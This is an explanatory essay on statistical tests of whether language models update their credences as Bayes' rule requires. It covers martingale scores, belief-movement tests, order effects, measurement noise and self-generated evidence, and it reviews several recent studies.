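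In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) apply Zellner's idea to language models. Their "information processing gap" is "the deviation from Bayes updates". They compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced almost exactly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models have misspecified probability models of the world, so exact Bayesian calculation reproduces the errors in those models.

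A system can fail this test because its likelihoods are wrong, even if its posterior is the best of its four answers. For example, it may judge well how probable an invasion is after a call-up but misjudge how often countries call up reservists without invading. Training it to follow its stated likelihoods, as Atwell and colleagues did with Llama, could then make its forecasts worse.

### Checking the likelihoods from outside

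The evaluator can learn which answers to distrust by comparing them with real outcomes. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, using medical records of people with and without diabetes. They gave seven models a random part of each patient's measurements and obtained a prior, then revealed the rest and obtained a posterior. They also obtained the likelihoods and calculated the posterior each model should have reached.

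The reported and calculated posteriors had a root mean square difference of about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For all seven models except GPT-4o, both the calculated posterior and the prior predicted the diagnosis better than the reported posterior, even though the prior used fewer measurements. The models had to answer with a single character, T or F, whose probability served as the credence, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

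In the diabetes records that Pal and colleagues studied, most models' likelihoods contained useful information that their reported posteriors did not reflect. In many of Chen and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, the likelihoods were the weaker part. An evaluator cannot identify either pattern from the inconsistency alone, and so should score the prior, the reported posterior and the calculated posterior separately when outcomes are available.

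She can also check the likelihoods. A likelihood is a forecast of the evidence given that the hypothesis is true, or given that it is false, so she can test it on cases where the truth is known. For example, she can take 200 emails that turned out to be phishing, ask the system how probable a flag was for each, and compare its answers with the number the filter flagged. The system that has the filter backwards would predict about 12 flags, while a filter with a 60% detection rate would produce about 120. She should do the same with harmless emails, since the likelihood ratio depends on both rates.

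Where she has no such records, she can compare the system's likelihood ratio with the range that several experts would accept. A ratio of 0.1 for a flag is far below the range of 5 to 20 she adopted for the phishing filter, so the system would fail this check even though it is perfectly consistent. For some tasks she can calculate the likelihoods from the process that produces the evidence, as Sobotka and colleagues did when they calculated expected shifts from the opponent's actual strategies. Axiom checks, such as whether the probabilities of a flag and of no flag add up to 1, can't replace these comparisons, because the backwards system would pass them too.

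An outside check is harder to find for the question about an invasion, because there may be few comparable crises and the system may remember from its training data how they ended. The evaluator could remove the names and dates, or use crises that began after the training data ended. With only a handful of cases, though, she could detect a likelihood that was wrong by a factor of ten but probably not one wrong by a factor of two.

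## Tests on a series of beliefs when the evidence is not modelled

An evaluator can check a system against its own likelihoods only if someone can identify the evidence, which is often impossible. For example, a system that forecasts an election for six months may read thousands of news items while its credence in one party's victory goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. The evaluator has these four numbers but doesn't know what caused each change. She can still use them, because Bayes' rule limits how a series of credences can move on average, whatever the evidence was.

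### Why the next change should average zero

The limit follows from the law of total probability. In the earlier example, an email has a 5% chance of being phishing, and the filter flags 60% of phishing emails and 6% of harmless ones. A system using these figures should expect a flag with probability 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 8.7%. A flag would raise its credence that the email is phishing to 34.5%, and no flag would lower it to 2.2%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average of these two credences is 0.087 × 0.345 + 0.913 × 0.022, which equals the original 5%.

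Whatever the evidence, a Bayesian's present credence equals the expected value of her next one, calculated with her own probabilities. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If she expected her credence to rise, she would already have a reason to raise it.

The system in the example can be 91% sure that its credence in phishing is about to fall, but it can't expect a fall on average, because the rare rise is much larger than the common drop. The common summary of the property, "the direction of a rational update is unpredictable", is therefore not quite right, and an evaluator who only counted rises and falls would fail a perfect Bayesian. The size of a change can be predictable too, since any forecaster knows that election night will change her credences a lot.

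Because the next change in credence has an expected value of zero given all the information the system has, it must be uncorrelated with any part of that information, such as the present credence or the last change. The evaluator can pick one of these quantities and check across many questions whether it correlates with the next change. She doesn't need a prior, likelihoods or correct answers, so she can apply the test to opinions as easily as to forecasts.

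### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the present credence. They take a system's credence on many questions before and after it reasons about them, and fit a straight line:

change in credence = M × prior credence + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose a system starts four questions at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its credences change by −0.04, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.04. The low credences fell and the high ones rose, so the slope is positive, at 0.13. He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment, because the system tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. A negative score means it tends to move back towards the middle. A Bayesian who satisfies the martingale property across these questions should score about zero.

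The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The first were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that were settled only after the models' training data ended. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite counterarguments. The third asked whether to accept a paper submitted to a machine learning conference, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either wrote out a chain of thought or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to stick to its initial view.

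A judge model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The rating of the opening served as the prior, and later ratings showed how the belief moved. With six models and three prompts, each kind of question has eighteen published scores per reasoning method, and they average as follows:

| Kind of question | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
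| Forecasting | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper reviews | 0.057 | 0.143 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to stick to its initial view, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. He and colleagues give an average of 0.086 for paper reviews with chain of thought, which matches these scores only if we drop the minus signs. In the debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

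Each score applies to a single step of reasoning, so even small scores compound over many steps. If a system scores 0.04 at every step and its average credence is stable, a belief that starts 20 points above the average will be about 30 points above it after ten steps. With a score of 0.10, it would be more than 50 points above.

He and colleagues also report that models forecast less accurately in the set-ups where the Martingale Score was further from zero. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. When models forecast with chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to slightly better accuracy than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 to slightly worse. The link remained when they controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate this link for paper reviews, and suggest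 that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin proposed an earlier test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), based on the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. They measure the movement of a series of credences by the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a credence p by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

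In their example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both land heads. It starts at 25%, then rises to 50% if the first toss lands heads or falls to 0% if it lands tails.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
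| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero. Movement has to equal the drop in uncertainty only on average, and no single series here has a movement of exactly 3/16.

The election forecaster whose credence went from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44% has a movement of 0.21. Her uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246, so she has changed her mind a lot but learned nothing on balance. If her party then loses, her total movement will be 0.40, whereas a Bayesian starting at 35% should expect 0.228. One such series is weak evidence against her, since campaigns can have real surprises, but a hundred would be hard to explain that way.

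If a credence goes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (1 − 2p)(q − p). This is positive when the credence moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so excess movement measures how strongly credences drift back towards 50%.

To see why over-reaction produces such a drift, suppose the prior is 25% and a signal points to the truth 75% of the time. A Bayesian moves to 50% with probability 0.375 and to 10% otherwise, which averages 25%. A system that gives the evidence twice its proper weight moves to 75% or 3.6%. Its average is about 30%, because it has far more room to overshoot upwards than downwards. A system that gives the evidence half its proper weight moves to 37% or 16%, and averages just under 24%.

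Neglecting the prior also causes excess movement, while giving it too much weight causes too little movement, at least when there is one piece of evidence and the starting credence is correct. An evaluator who finds excess movement therefore can't tell from that alone whether the system gave the evidence too much weight or the prior too little. She can separate these errors by estimating the two weights in Grether's regression, but only if she knows the likelihoods.

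### The forecasters, and how much data the test needs

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to have beliefs that moved a lot on others, which suggests a stable trait. The predictions of an algorithm that forecasts baseball games during play moved slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as uncertainty fell, once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

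The number of observations doesn't reliably show whether an evaluator has enough data. For example, if a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, each day without one slightly raises his chances. If he reaches election day without a gaffe, a perfect Bayesian will have raised its forecast hundreds of times by small amounts. An evaluator who applied a standard significance test to those changes would find overwhelming evidence of irrationality, because the test doesn't account for the large drop that a gaffe would have caused.

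Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the standard test only when the total movement across all the series is at least 3, a rule of thumb they chose from simulations. A question that starts at 50% and gets settled contributes 0.25 on average, so about a dozen are enough. A question that starts at 5% contributes less than 0.05, so the evaluator would need more than sixty.

She can sometimes reject a single series for moving too much. If a question will be settled and the system starts it at 50%, movement above about 2.07 has less than a 5% chance under Bayesian updating. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would exceed that. She can't reject a single series for moving too little, because a Bayesian can reach certainty in very small steps, like the observer of the careful politician.

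The evaluator doesn't have to record every change in belief. If she asks only once a week, her series is that of a reasoner who receives each week's evidence at once, and the equality still holds in expectation. But she should choose her questions before she sees the series, because if she picks the ones with the largest reversals, she will find excess movement in any system.

### What both tests miss

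The two measures are closely related because both compare the change in credence with the credence before it. When credences don't drift up or down on average, or when the prior credences average 50%, excess movement per step equals −2 times the Martingale Score times the variance of the prior credences. Under either condition, a negative Martingale Score guarantees excess movement, so reporting both does not provide independent confirmation.

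They also miss some of the same errors. Excess movement is always zero for a change that starts at 50%, so a system that goes from 50% to 75% on every question passes. The constant in the Martingale Score's equation absorbs any change that is the same for all questions, so a system that raises every credence by ten points has a slope of zero and passes too. The evaluator can catch both systems by also checking that the average change is zero, provided that her wording of the questions doesn't make half the changes cancel the other half.

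A system that never changes its mind has a Martingale Score of zero and no excess movement, even if it ignored decisive evidence. Augenblick and Rabin consider this result reasonable in some settings, since a Bayesian can fail to notice a signal, though perhaps not a glaring one. If the questions have been settled, the evaluator can add the true answer to the end of each series as a credence of 0 or 1. This exposes many systems that would otherwise pass. It also reveals an assumption that matters much more than the blind spots.

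### Whose expectation it is

The martingale property applies to expectations calculated from a system's own probabilities. The evaluator doesn't observe these expectations, so she averages over what happened instead. Her average agrees with the system's expectation only if the system's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Suppose three systems each give their credences on a large set of questions, half of them with a high credence and half with a low one. Then they learn the answers, and each moves to 0 or 1 exactly as Bayes' rule requires:

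| Credences before the answer | Share that prove true | Martingale Score | Average movement | Average reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 70% and 30% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 80% and 20% | +2 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The first system was overconfident. Its credences of 0.9 fell by 0.2 on average and its credences of 0.1 rose by 0.2, so the slope is −0.4/0.8, or −0.5. The last system was too cautious. Its credences of 0.6 rose by 0.2 on average and its credences of 0.4 fell by 0.2, so the slope is 0.4/0.2, or 2. Both systems updated correctly from starting credences that were wrong by 20 points, but on the usual reading of these slopes, the first over-reacts to evidence and the last is entrenched. The slopes differ in size because the starting credences were 0.8 apart in the first system and only 0.2 apart in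 the last.

Augenblick and Rabin explicitly assume a Bayesian whose prior matches the objective probability of the event, which is a reasonable idealisation for coin tosses. Without this assumption, the 20% excess among the human forecasters could come partly from overconfident starting forecasts.

For the same reason, a positive Martingale Score can accompany an improvement. Suppose a model hedges at first, giving 0.6 to claims of which 80% prove true and 0.4 to claims of which 20% prove true. After reasoning, it gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Every update goes in the direction the model already leaned, which produces a score of 2, but the final credences match the frequencies exactly. The link He and colleagues found between the score and accuracy suggests that their models were not usually improving in this way on the forecasting questions. They found higher scores for opinions, but opinions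 have no outcomes that could rule out such an improvement.

### Molavi's theorem

To update correctly, a system needs correct expectations about the evidence as well as a reasonable prior. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) asks what an analyst could conclude from a large group's beliefs before and after new information, without knowing what the members expected that information to be. He otherwise makes the analyst's task easier by assuming that the members share a prior, draw their signals independently from the same source and interpret them in the same way, and that the analyst observes their beliefs without error.

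Molavi proves that the analyst can hardly reject anything. When there are finitely many possible states of the world, the beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if nobody ends up giving a positive probability to a state that had a prior of zero. If the prior gives every state some probability, any distribution of posteriors is permissible. (With infinitely many states he needs a slightly stronger condition, which limits how much the average posterior can exceed the prior on any event.)

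In his example, there are two states, H and L, and everyone begins with a credence of 50% in H. Afterwards, a quarter of the group is at 80% and the rest are certain of H. Everybody has moved the same way, which looks like a flagrant violation of the martingale property. But suppose they all started with this probability model:

| | Signal that leads to 80% | Signal that leads to certainty | A third signal |
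|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| L is true | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, as the prior requires. The probability of H is 0.25/0.3125, or 80%, after the first signal and 100% after the second. Members of the group thought there was a 44% chance of the third signal, which would have proved that L was true, so their expected posterior for H was still 50%. Each member updated perfectly according to their model of the evidence, but the model was wrong, and the third signal never came.

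He and colleagues cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property is "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality". Molavi's paper does contain a result of this kind, but it assumes that people have correct beliefs about the distribution of signals. Under that condition, their beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule exactly when the average posterior equals the prior. Molavi includes the result to show how much depends on the condition, and his main theorem is about what happens without it. He and colleagues leave the condition out, which makes a failed test look like stronger evidence of a failure to update than it is.

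Their score doesn't depend on the citation, though, and they have good reason to care about what it measures, because people who consult a model want its conclusions to be accurate. If an outsider can predict from the model's initial belief which way that belief will move on average, the model has missed a pattern it could have used, whether the fault is in its reasoning or its prior expectations.

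Molavi's excuse is also less convincing when there are many rounds of signals. His group receives only one round, but a forecaster who expects the third signal every month and never sees it should start to doubt her model, unless she was certain of it from the beginning. Here too, there should be a plausible reason to believe the alternative model, as Noor and Yang require.

The evaluator can reduce her dependence on the assumption by using the coherence check based on the law of total probability, for example by asking the system about the possible results of a poll before she releases it. A system that fails this check is making an error even if its model of the world is wrong. But she has to be able to describe the evidence in advance, which these tests were meant to avoid.

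### Measurement noise

A system can also fail these tests because its credences are measured with random error. Suppose its belief stays at 0.70. If the first reading is 0.82, the next will probably be lower, and if the first is 0.58, the next will probably be higher. The system then appears to retreat towards the middle even though its belief has not changed.

This effect grows with the size of the noise relative to the real differences between questions. If the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the readings have a variance of 0.0625 + 0.01 = 0.0725. The error in the first reading enters the measured change with a minus sign, which biases the slope by −0.01/0.0725, or about −0.14. This bias is larger in magnitude than almost all the scores He and colleagues found with chain of thought.

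Noise also increases excess movement, by twice its variance at each change. With the same noise as before, that adds 0.02 per change, or 0.2 over ten changes, which is nearly as much as the 0.25 of movement expected when a question starts at 50% and gets settled. The effect is often smaller in practice, because readings can't vary much when a credence is close to 0 or 1. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, readings that ranged over 20 points at a true credence of 50% raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction only from 1 to 1.08. To explain the 20% excess among the forecasters, noise would have to spread readings at 50% over nearly 50 points, and Augenblick and Rabin consider that far from reasonable. Rounding has a small and erratic effect on their measure.

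If an evaluator has measured the noise by repeating her questions, she can remove the bias. With an observed slope M, a variance V in the first readings and a noise variance s², the corrected slope is

(M × V + s²) / (V − s²)

For the system that never changed its beliefs, this gives (−0.01 + 0.01)/0.0625, or zero. A simpler precaution is to ask for the prior twice, in separate conversations, then use one answer as the prior in the regression and subtract the other from the posterior to get the change. The errors in the two answers are independent, so they no longer create a false slope, though they still make a real slope look somewhat flatter.

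Neither remedy works for errors that persist. If a judge model rates cautious prose as a credence of 60% and confident prose as 80%, a chain of thought that opens tentatively and closes firmly will appear to show rising credence even if the system's view never changed. This could explain some of the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, since they took the opening of each answer as the prior. Random noise could not explain it, because noise lowers the score. Their judge's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models. If some of that disagreement is random, their positive scores are probably too low.

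Whether the evaluator should correct for noise depends on what she is judging. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random changes in a person's actual beliefs are a failing that the test should detect. A user who asks a model the same question on Monday and Tuesday gets answers that include the random variation, so for that user's purposes the test result should include it too.

### Models that choose experiments

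In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected both measures for noise and found the opposite of entrenchment. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven published sets of experimental results on subjects such as protein design, chemical reactions and metal catalysts. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments, received their results and tried to find the best combination of ingredients.

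Some prompts gave the real names of the ingredients, and others replaced most of them with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept their chemical properties. A third version hid the chemistry entirely, and the models chose among options such as makes of car and species of tree. This let Akke and colleagues vary how much prior knowledge the models could use without changing the data.

A judge model read each model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred these probabilities from the experiments that the models chose. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76 across more than 670,000 beliefs, so the stated reasoning was at least related to the choice of experiments.

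At every step and with every kind of prompt, the models' beliefs moved too much and the Martingale Score was negative. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models over-react to incoming data rather than cling to what they already knew. The models also chose experiments very similar to the ones they had already seen. Akke and colleagues attribute this to the models' fixation on whatever data is in the prompt, though it could look like clinging to a prior.

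The noise correction doesn't explain the conflict with He and colleagues, since correcting their scores would make them more positive. The difference in tasks is a better explanation, because most of the earlier models' movement came from reasoning about information they already had, while these models received new results in every round. These models are also newer. An evaluator shouldn't treat entrenchment or over-reaction as a fixed trait of language models, and should test a system on the kind of evidence it will receive in use.

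It is less certain that the models over-reacted by giving the data too much weight. The negative score and the excess movement are nearly the same finding, for the reason given above, so the second adds little evidence to the first. An overconfident prior would also produce both. A chemist who is 90% sure of a ligand when she should be 60% sure will, on average, rightly change her mind a great deal after the first experiment. The large first step therefore fits an overconfident prior as well as it fits over-reaction. When the options were cars and trees, the models had no grounds for preferring any of them at the start, so any strong initial preference was a fault in the prior.

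Akke and colleagues present their Bayesian reference as a diagnostic and don't claim it is the best policy for discovery. Satisfying the martingale property is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be good at finding good experiments.

### Finding the fault

Suppose an evaluator records a system's credence that each of 300 emails is phishing, before and after it sees who sent the email, and gets a Martingale Score of −0.20. A failed test like this shows that something is wrong with the updating, the probability model or the measurement, but the evaluator needs further evidence to tell which.

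She can check the measurement noise first, because that only requires repeating the questions. If the first readings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has one of 0.05, the corrected slope is −0.17, so noise explains little of the result. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.11, the corrected slope would be close to zero and she would have no grounds to fault the system.

Next she can compare the starting credences with the truth. If 90% of the emails that the system rated at 90% were phishing, and its other ratings were equally accurate, an overconfident prior can't be the cause. The sender's name must then have moved the credences away from the truth on average. If only 75% of those emails were phishing, some lowering of the 90% credence was correct, and she should mark the system down for its starting credence instead.

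The remaining possibilities are that the system has a wrong idea of how often phishing comes from familiar addresses, or that it knows the right figures and combines them badly. She can distinguish between these by putting the figures in the prompt and repeating the test. If the slope disappears, the system can update correctly when it has the right likelihoods, so its own were probably wrong. If the slope remains, the system is probably combining the figures badly.

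She should also check whether the 300 emails are independent. If 200 of them came from one campaign that impersonated a trusted supplier, the system's errors on those 200 all come from a single mistake about that supplier. The standard error of the slope assumes independent cases, so it would make the slope look much more certain than it is. The same problem arises with forecasts, where one unexpected war can affect the outcomes of fifty questions at once and make a sensible forecaster look biased for a year.

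When the beliefs are opinions, an evaluator can't compare the starting credences with the truth, since no later event will settle whether a moral view was correct. She can still remove the noise and find that a model's first impression predicts where its reasoning will lead. But she can't determine from the score whether the model should have been more confident at the start or less confident at the end.

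## Tests of order, repetition and self-generated evidence

An evaluator can present the same evidence in two ways and compare the system's answers, even when no event will settle the question. Suppose a system reads five arguments about a moral view and ends with 65% confidence in it, but with 45% when it reads the same arguments in reverse order. Unless the order itself carries information, at least one of those answers is wrong. The evaluator can conclude this without specifying a prior, a likelihood or a correct answer.

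### Changes that should make no difference

She can make five changes of this kind. Each prediction holds only under certain background assumptions:

| Change to the prompt | Prediction | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Put the observations in another order | Same final credence | The process stays the same over time, and nobody chose the order to make a point |
| Give the observations together, not one at a time | Same final credence | The observations are the same, and their timing carries no information |
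| Repeat a report the system already has | No change | The system can tell that it is the same report and not a second observation |
| Reword the evidence | Same final credence | Both wordings mean the same and suggest the same source |
| Add an irrelevant fact | No change | The fact is independent of the hypothesis given the rest of the evidence, and its inclusion is not a hint |

The first prediction applies to exchangeable observations, meaning that every ordering of them has the same probability. Such observations don't have to be independent. If someone draws balls from an urn without putting them back, each draw changes the odds for the next, but red then black is still as probable as black then red.

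Order does matter when the process can change between observations. Suppose a machine is equally likely to start the day well adjusted, so that 90% of its parts pass inspection, or badly adjusted, so that 30% do. If the adjustment never changes, the next part has a 64% chance of passing after two passes and a failure, in any order. But if there is a 10% chance that the adjustment switches after each part, the next part has a 70% chance of passing when the failure came first and 53% when it came last. A system that gives recent failures more weight is therefore wrong only if the adjustment can't change, so the prompt should specify whether it can.

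A test of repetition can use the doubtful device from earlier, whose positive reading should raise a credence from 50% to 86%. If the prompt mentions the same reading again, the answer should stay at 86%. A system that counts the reading twice will answer 97%, which would be correct if the second reading came from another such device.

Adding an irrelevant fact is harder than it looks, because people usually mention things that matter. A system told that an email arrived on a Tuesday may reasonably treat the day as relevant. The evaluator can avoid this by giving a day in every version and changing only which day it is. Arnold and colleagues' comparison of a white and a Black schoolboy did this by stating the boy's race in both descriptions.

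In all five tests, two versions differ only if their answers are further apart than answers to exact repeats of one version.

### How people handle sequences

People's behavior is a useful baseline for tests of order and batching. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) gave participants four signals about which of two states was true and asked for a credence after each. Each signal was right 60% of the time for some participants and 80% for others. In some sequences, one signal conflicted with the other three, and Sarnoff varied when it arrived.

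Only a quarter to a third of participants showed an order effect. Their credences were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier, and they often ended up favouring the state that the evidence as a whole opposed. Starting from even odds, three signals for a state and one against it should leave a credence in that state of 69% with the weaker signals and 94% with the stronger.

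Sarnoff also tested whether a person's current credence sums up everything they have seen. For example, if a participant had reached 70% by watching signals and then saw another, Sarnoff compared the new credence with the one they gave when told that the prior was 70% and shown the same signal. Under Bayes' rule, the two should match. The credences formed step by step were more extreme, by up to 15 points, even among the majority who ignored the order of the signals.

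An evaluator can run the same comparison on a language model, but only with simple hypotheses like Sarnoff's. A 50% credence in heads, for example, could follow a thousand tosses or none, so it does not summarize the past evidence. The result also limits what she can learn from Grether's regression, which assumes that the current credence does summarize it. Versions of that model fitted Sarnoff's data poorly after the first signal, so the weights she estimates from single updates may not hold over a long conversation.

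### Evidence drawn from the system's own predictions

A language model can also produce the evidence for its own test, because it can predict the next observation. The evaluator shows it some draws from an urn, made with replacement, and reads its probability that the next ball is red. She picks a colour at random using that probability, adds it to the list as the next draw, and reads the model's new probability of red. She repeats this many times from the same starting list. The new probabilities should average to the original one.

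With two colours and one step, she can skip the sampling and try both. Suppose the system gives red 0.6 now and 0.65 after a red draw. Its probability after a blue draw, x, has to satisfy

0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × x = 0.6

so x must be 0.525. If the system gives 0.56 instead, the average is 0.614, and by its own probabilities it should already be more confident of red than it is.

The same numbers also pass an order test, because red then blue (0.6 × 0.35) and blue then red (0.4 × 0.525) both have a probability of 0.21.

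This test doesn't assume that the system's model of the world is correct. The draws arrive exactly as often as the system predicts, unlike the events in the tests on real forecasts. Even if the urn contained only blue balls, a system that gives red a probability of 0.6 would have to lower it to 0.525 after a blue draw. Molavi's group, which expected a third signal that never came, would pass because this test would produce that signal 44% of the time.

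De Finetti proved that if a system treats an unlimited series of draws as exchangeable, its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over the long-run share of red. Exchangeability is therefore especially useful when nobody can agree on a prior, because the evaluator doesn't have to know which prior that is. Every exchangeable series also meets a weaker requirement, the martingale property, so a system that clearly fails it on such draws isn't updating correctly from any prior.

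### Long continuations

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced this test for in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In the paper's hypothetical example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a headache trial and asks a model to fill in the other 50. The invented results contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for a real patient.

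In their simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues showed the models 50 zeros and ones, each with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being a one, and had them continue the list many times. They compared the first half of each continuation with the second half, and checked whether the average difference was within the range that a Bayesian's continuations would produce. With this much data, changing the Bayesian's prior hardly altered the range.

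For continuations of 25 numbers, most models were generally within the range, though GPT-4 was outside it in two of the three cases. Models failed more often for continuations of 100 numbers. When the data were measurements from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version in which short texts described patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

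Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their evidence supports this well if it means that the models they tested, which are now several generations old, do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. The long continuations are weaker evidence about updating than the short ones because, as they note, a model may lose track of the task at some point. If the chance of this is 1% per number, it will happen in 22% of continuations of 25 numbers and 63% of continuations of 100. They therefore concentrated on fairly short continuations and removed outliers.

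The model must also be unable to tell its own draws from the original data. GPT-4's interface labels text as coming from the user or the model, so Falck and colleagues requested one number at a time and moved each into the user's part of the prompt. Without this step, a model could sensibly give its own draws less weight than the original data, and the test would count that as a failure.

Gupta and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict using biased coins, finding that models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most deviations come from poor priors. The two results are compatible. A poor prior can't cause a failure in a test that accepts any prior, but updates that are roughly right at each step can still drift over a hundred steps.

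### What an order effect costs

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, usually receives information about each token's position, so it can respond to order even when order is meaningless. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that the important question is how much this harms its predictions. They claim that a model's predictions can be close to Bayesian when averaged over all orderings, even though its prediction for any one ordering deviates from the Bayesian one.

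Researchers shuffled lists of zeros and ones without changing how many of each they contained. GPT-4o mini's probability for the next number varied between orderings, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for lists of 20 and about 5 points for lists of 200.

Chlon and colleagues measure the effect of order by splitting a model's average KL divergence from a Bayesian into the divergence of the order-averaged prediction and the extra divergence from relying on a single ordering. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 for one ordering and 0.4 for another. Each answer has a divergence of 0.020 nats. The two answers average to the correct probability, so all of the divergence comes from relying on a single ordering.

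They also prove that a model whose answers vary a lot between orderings can't be close to a Bayesian who ignores order, whatever that Bayesian's prior. For two possible outcomes, the average divergence from such a Bayesian is at least the variance between orderings. GPT-4o mini's standard deviation of 10 percentage points therefore implies a divergence of at least 0.01 nats. An evaluator can use this bound to calculate a minimum for a system's error without choosing a reference prior.

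Chlon and colleagues consider the total divergence from a Bayesian's predictions small. After 256 zeros and ones, it was 0.020 bits (0.014 nats) for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. (They mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid infinite scores.) The models predict the next number well, but that is little evidence of whether they update correctly. After 256 observations, one more should move a Bayesian's prediction by less than half a percentage point. The 7B model's probabilities were off by about 4 points on average, which is many times larger than the update an evaluator would want to check.

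To find the source of the order effects, the researchers trained small transformers with and without information about position. The model without it gave practically identical answers for every ordering, because its design ignores the order of its inputs. The others' answers varied by less than 0.2 percentage points, far less than GPT-4o mini's, so position information makes order effects possible but doesn't explain why they are so large in a commercial model. Although the model that ignored order passed the order test perfectly, it didn't predict better than the others. Its average loss was the highest of the five small models, though by a tiny margin.

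Their remedy is to ask the question with several random orderings and average the answers. In two kinds of classification task with eight examples, the standard deviation between single orderings was about 13 and 19 points, and averaging over k orderings divided it by about √k. Sixteen orderings would reduce 19 points to about 5. Averaging also improved predictions when they shuffled passages of evidence for fact-checking questions. Averaging is a mistake where the order is itself informative, as in a patient's history. Most users will also ask only once, with the evidence in one order, so an evaluator should report the spread between orderings as well as the average.

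### Asking the same question a hundred times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the self-generated test from lists of numbers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer one question up to 100 times in a single response, choosing each answer at random according to its own probabilities. Before each answer, they measured the probability the model gave each option. The model learns nothing new about the question as it answers, so its average probabilities should stay the same.

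In Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to ask the question several times in separate conversations and put those answers, which they call seeds, at the start of the list. The other is to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities match its later ones. Both reduced the drift, and the fine-tuned models drifted least.

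They also checked whether the resulting probabilities were any good. These are Llama's results on a set of common-sense questions, where the calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right:

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
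| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

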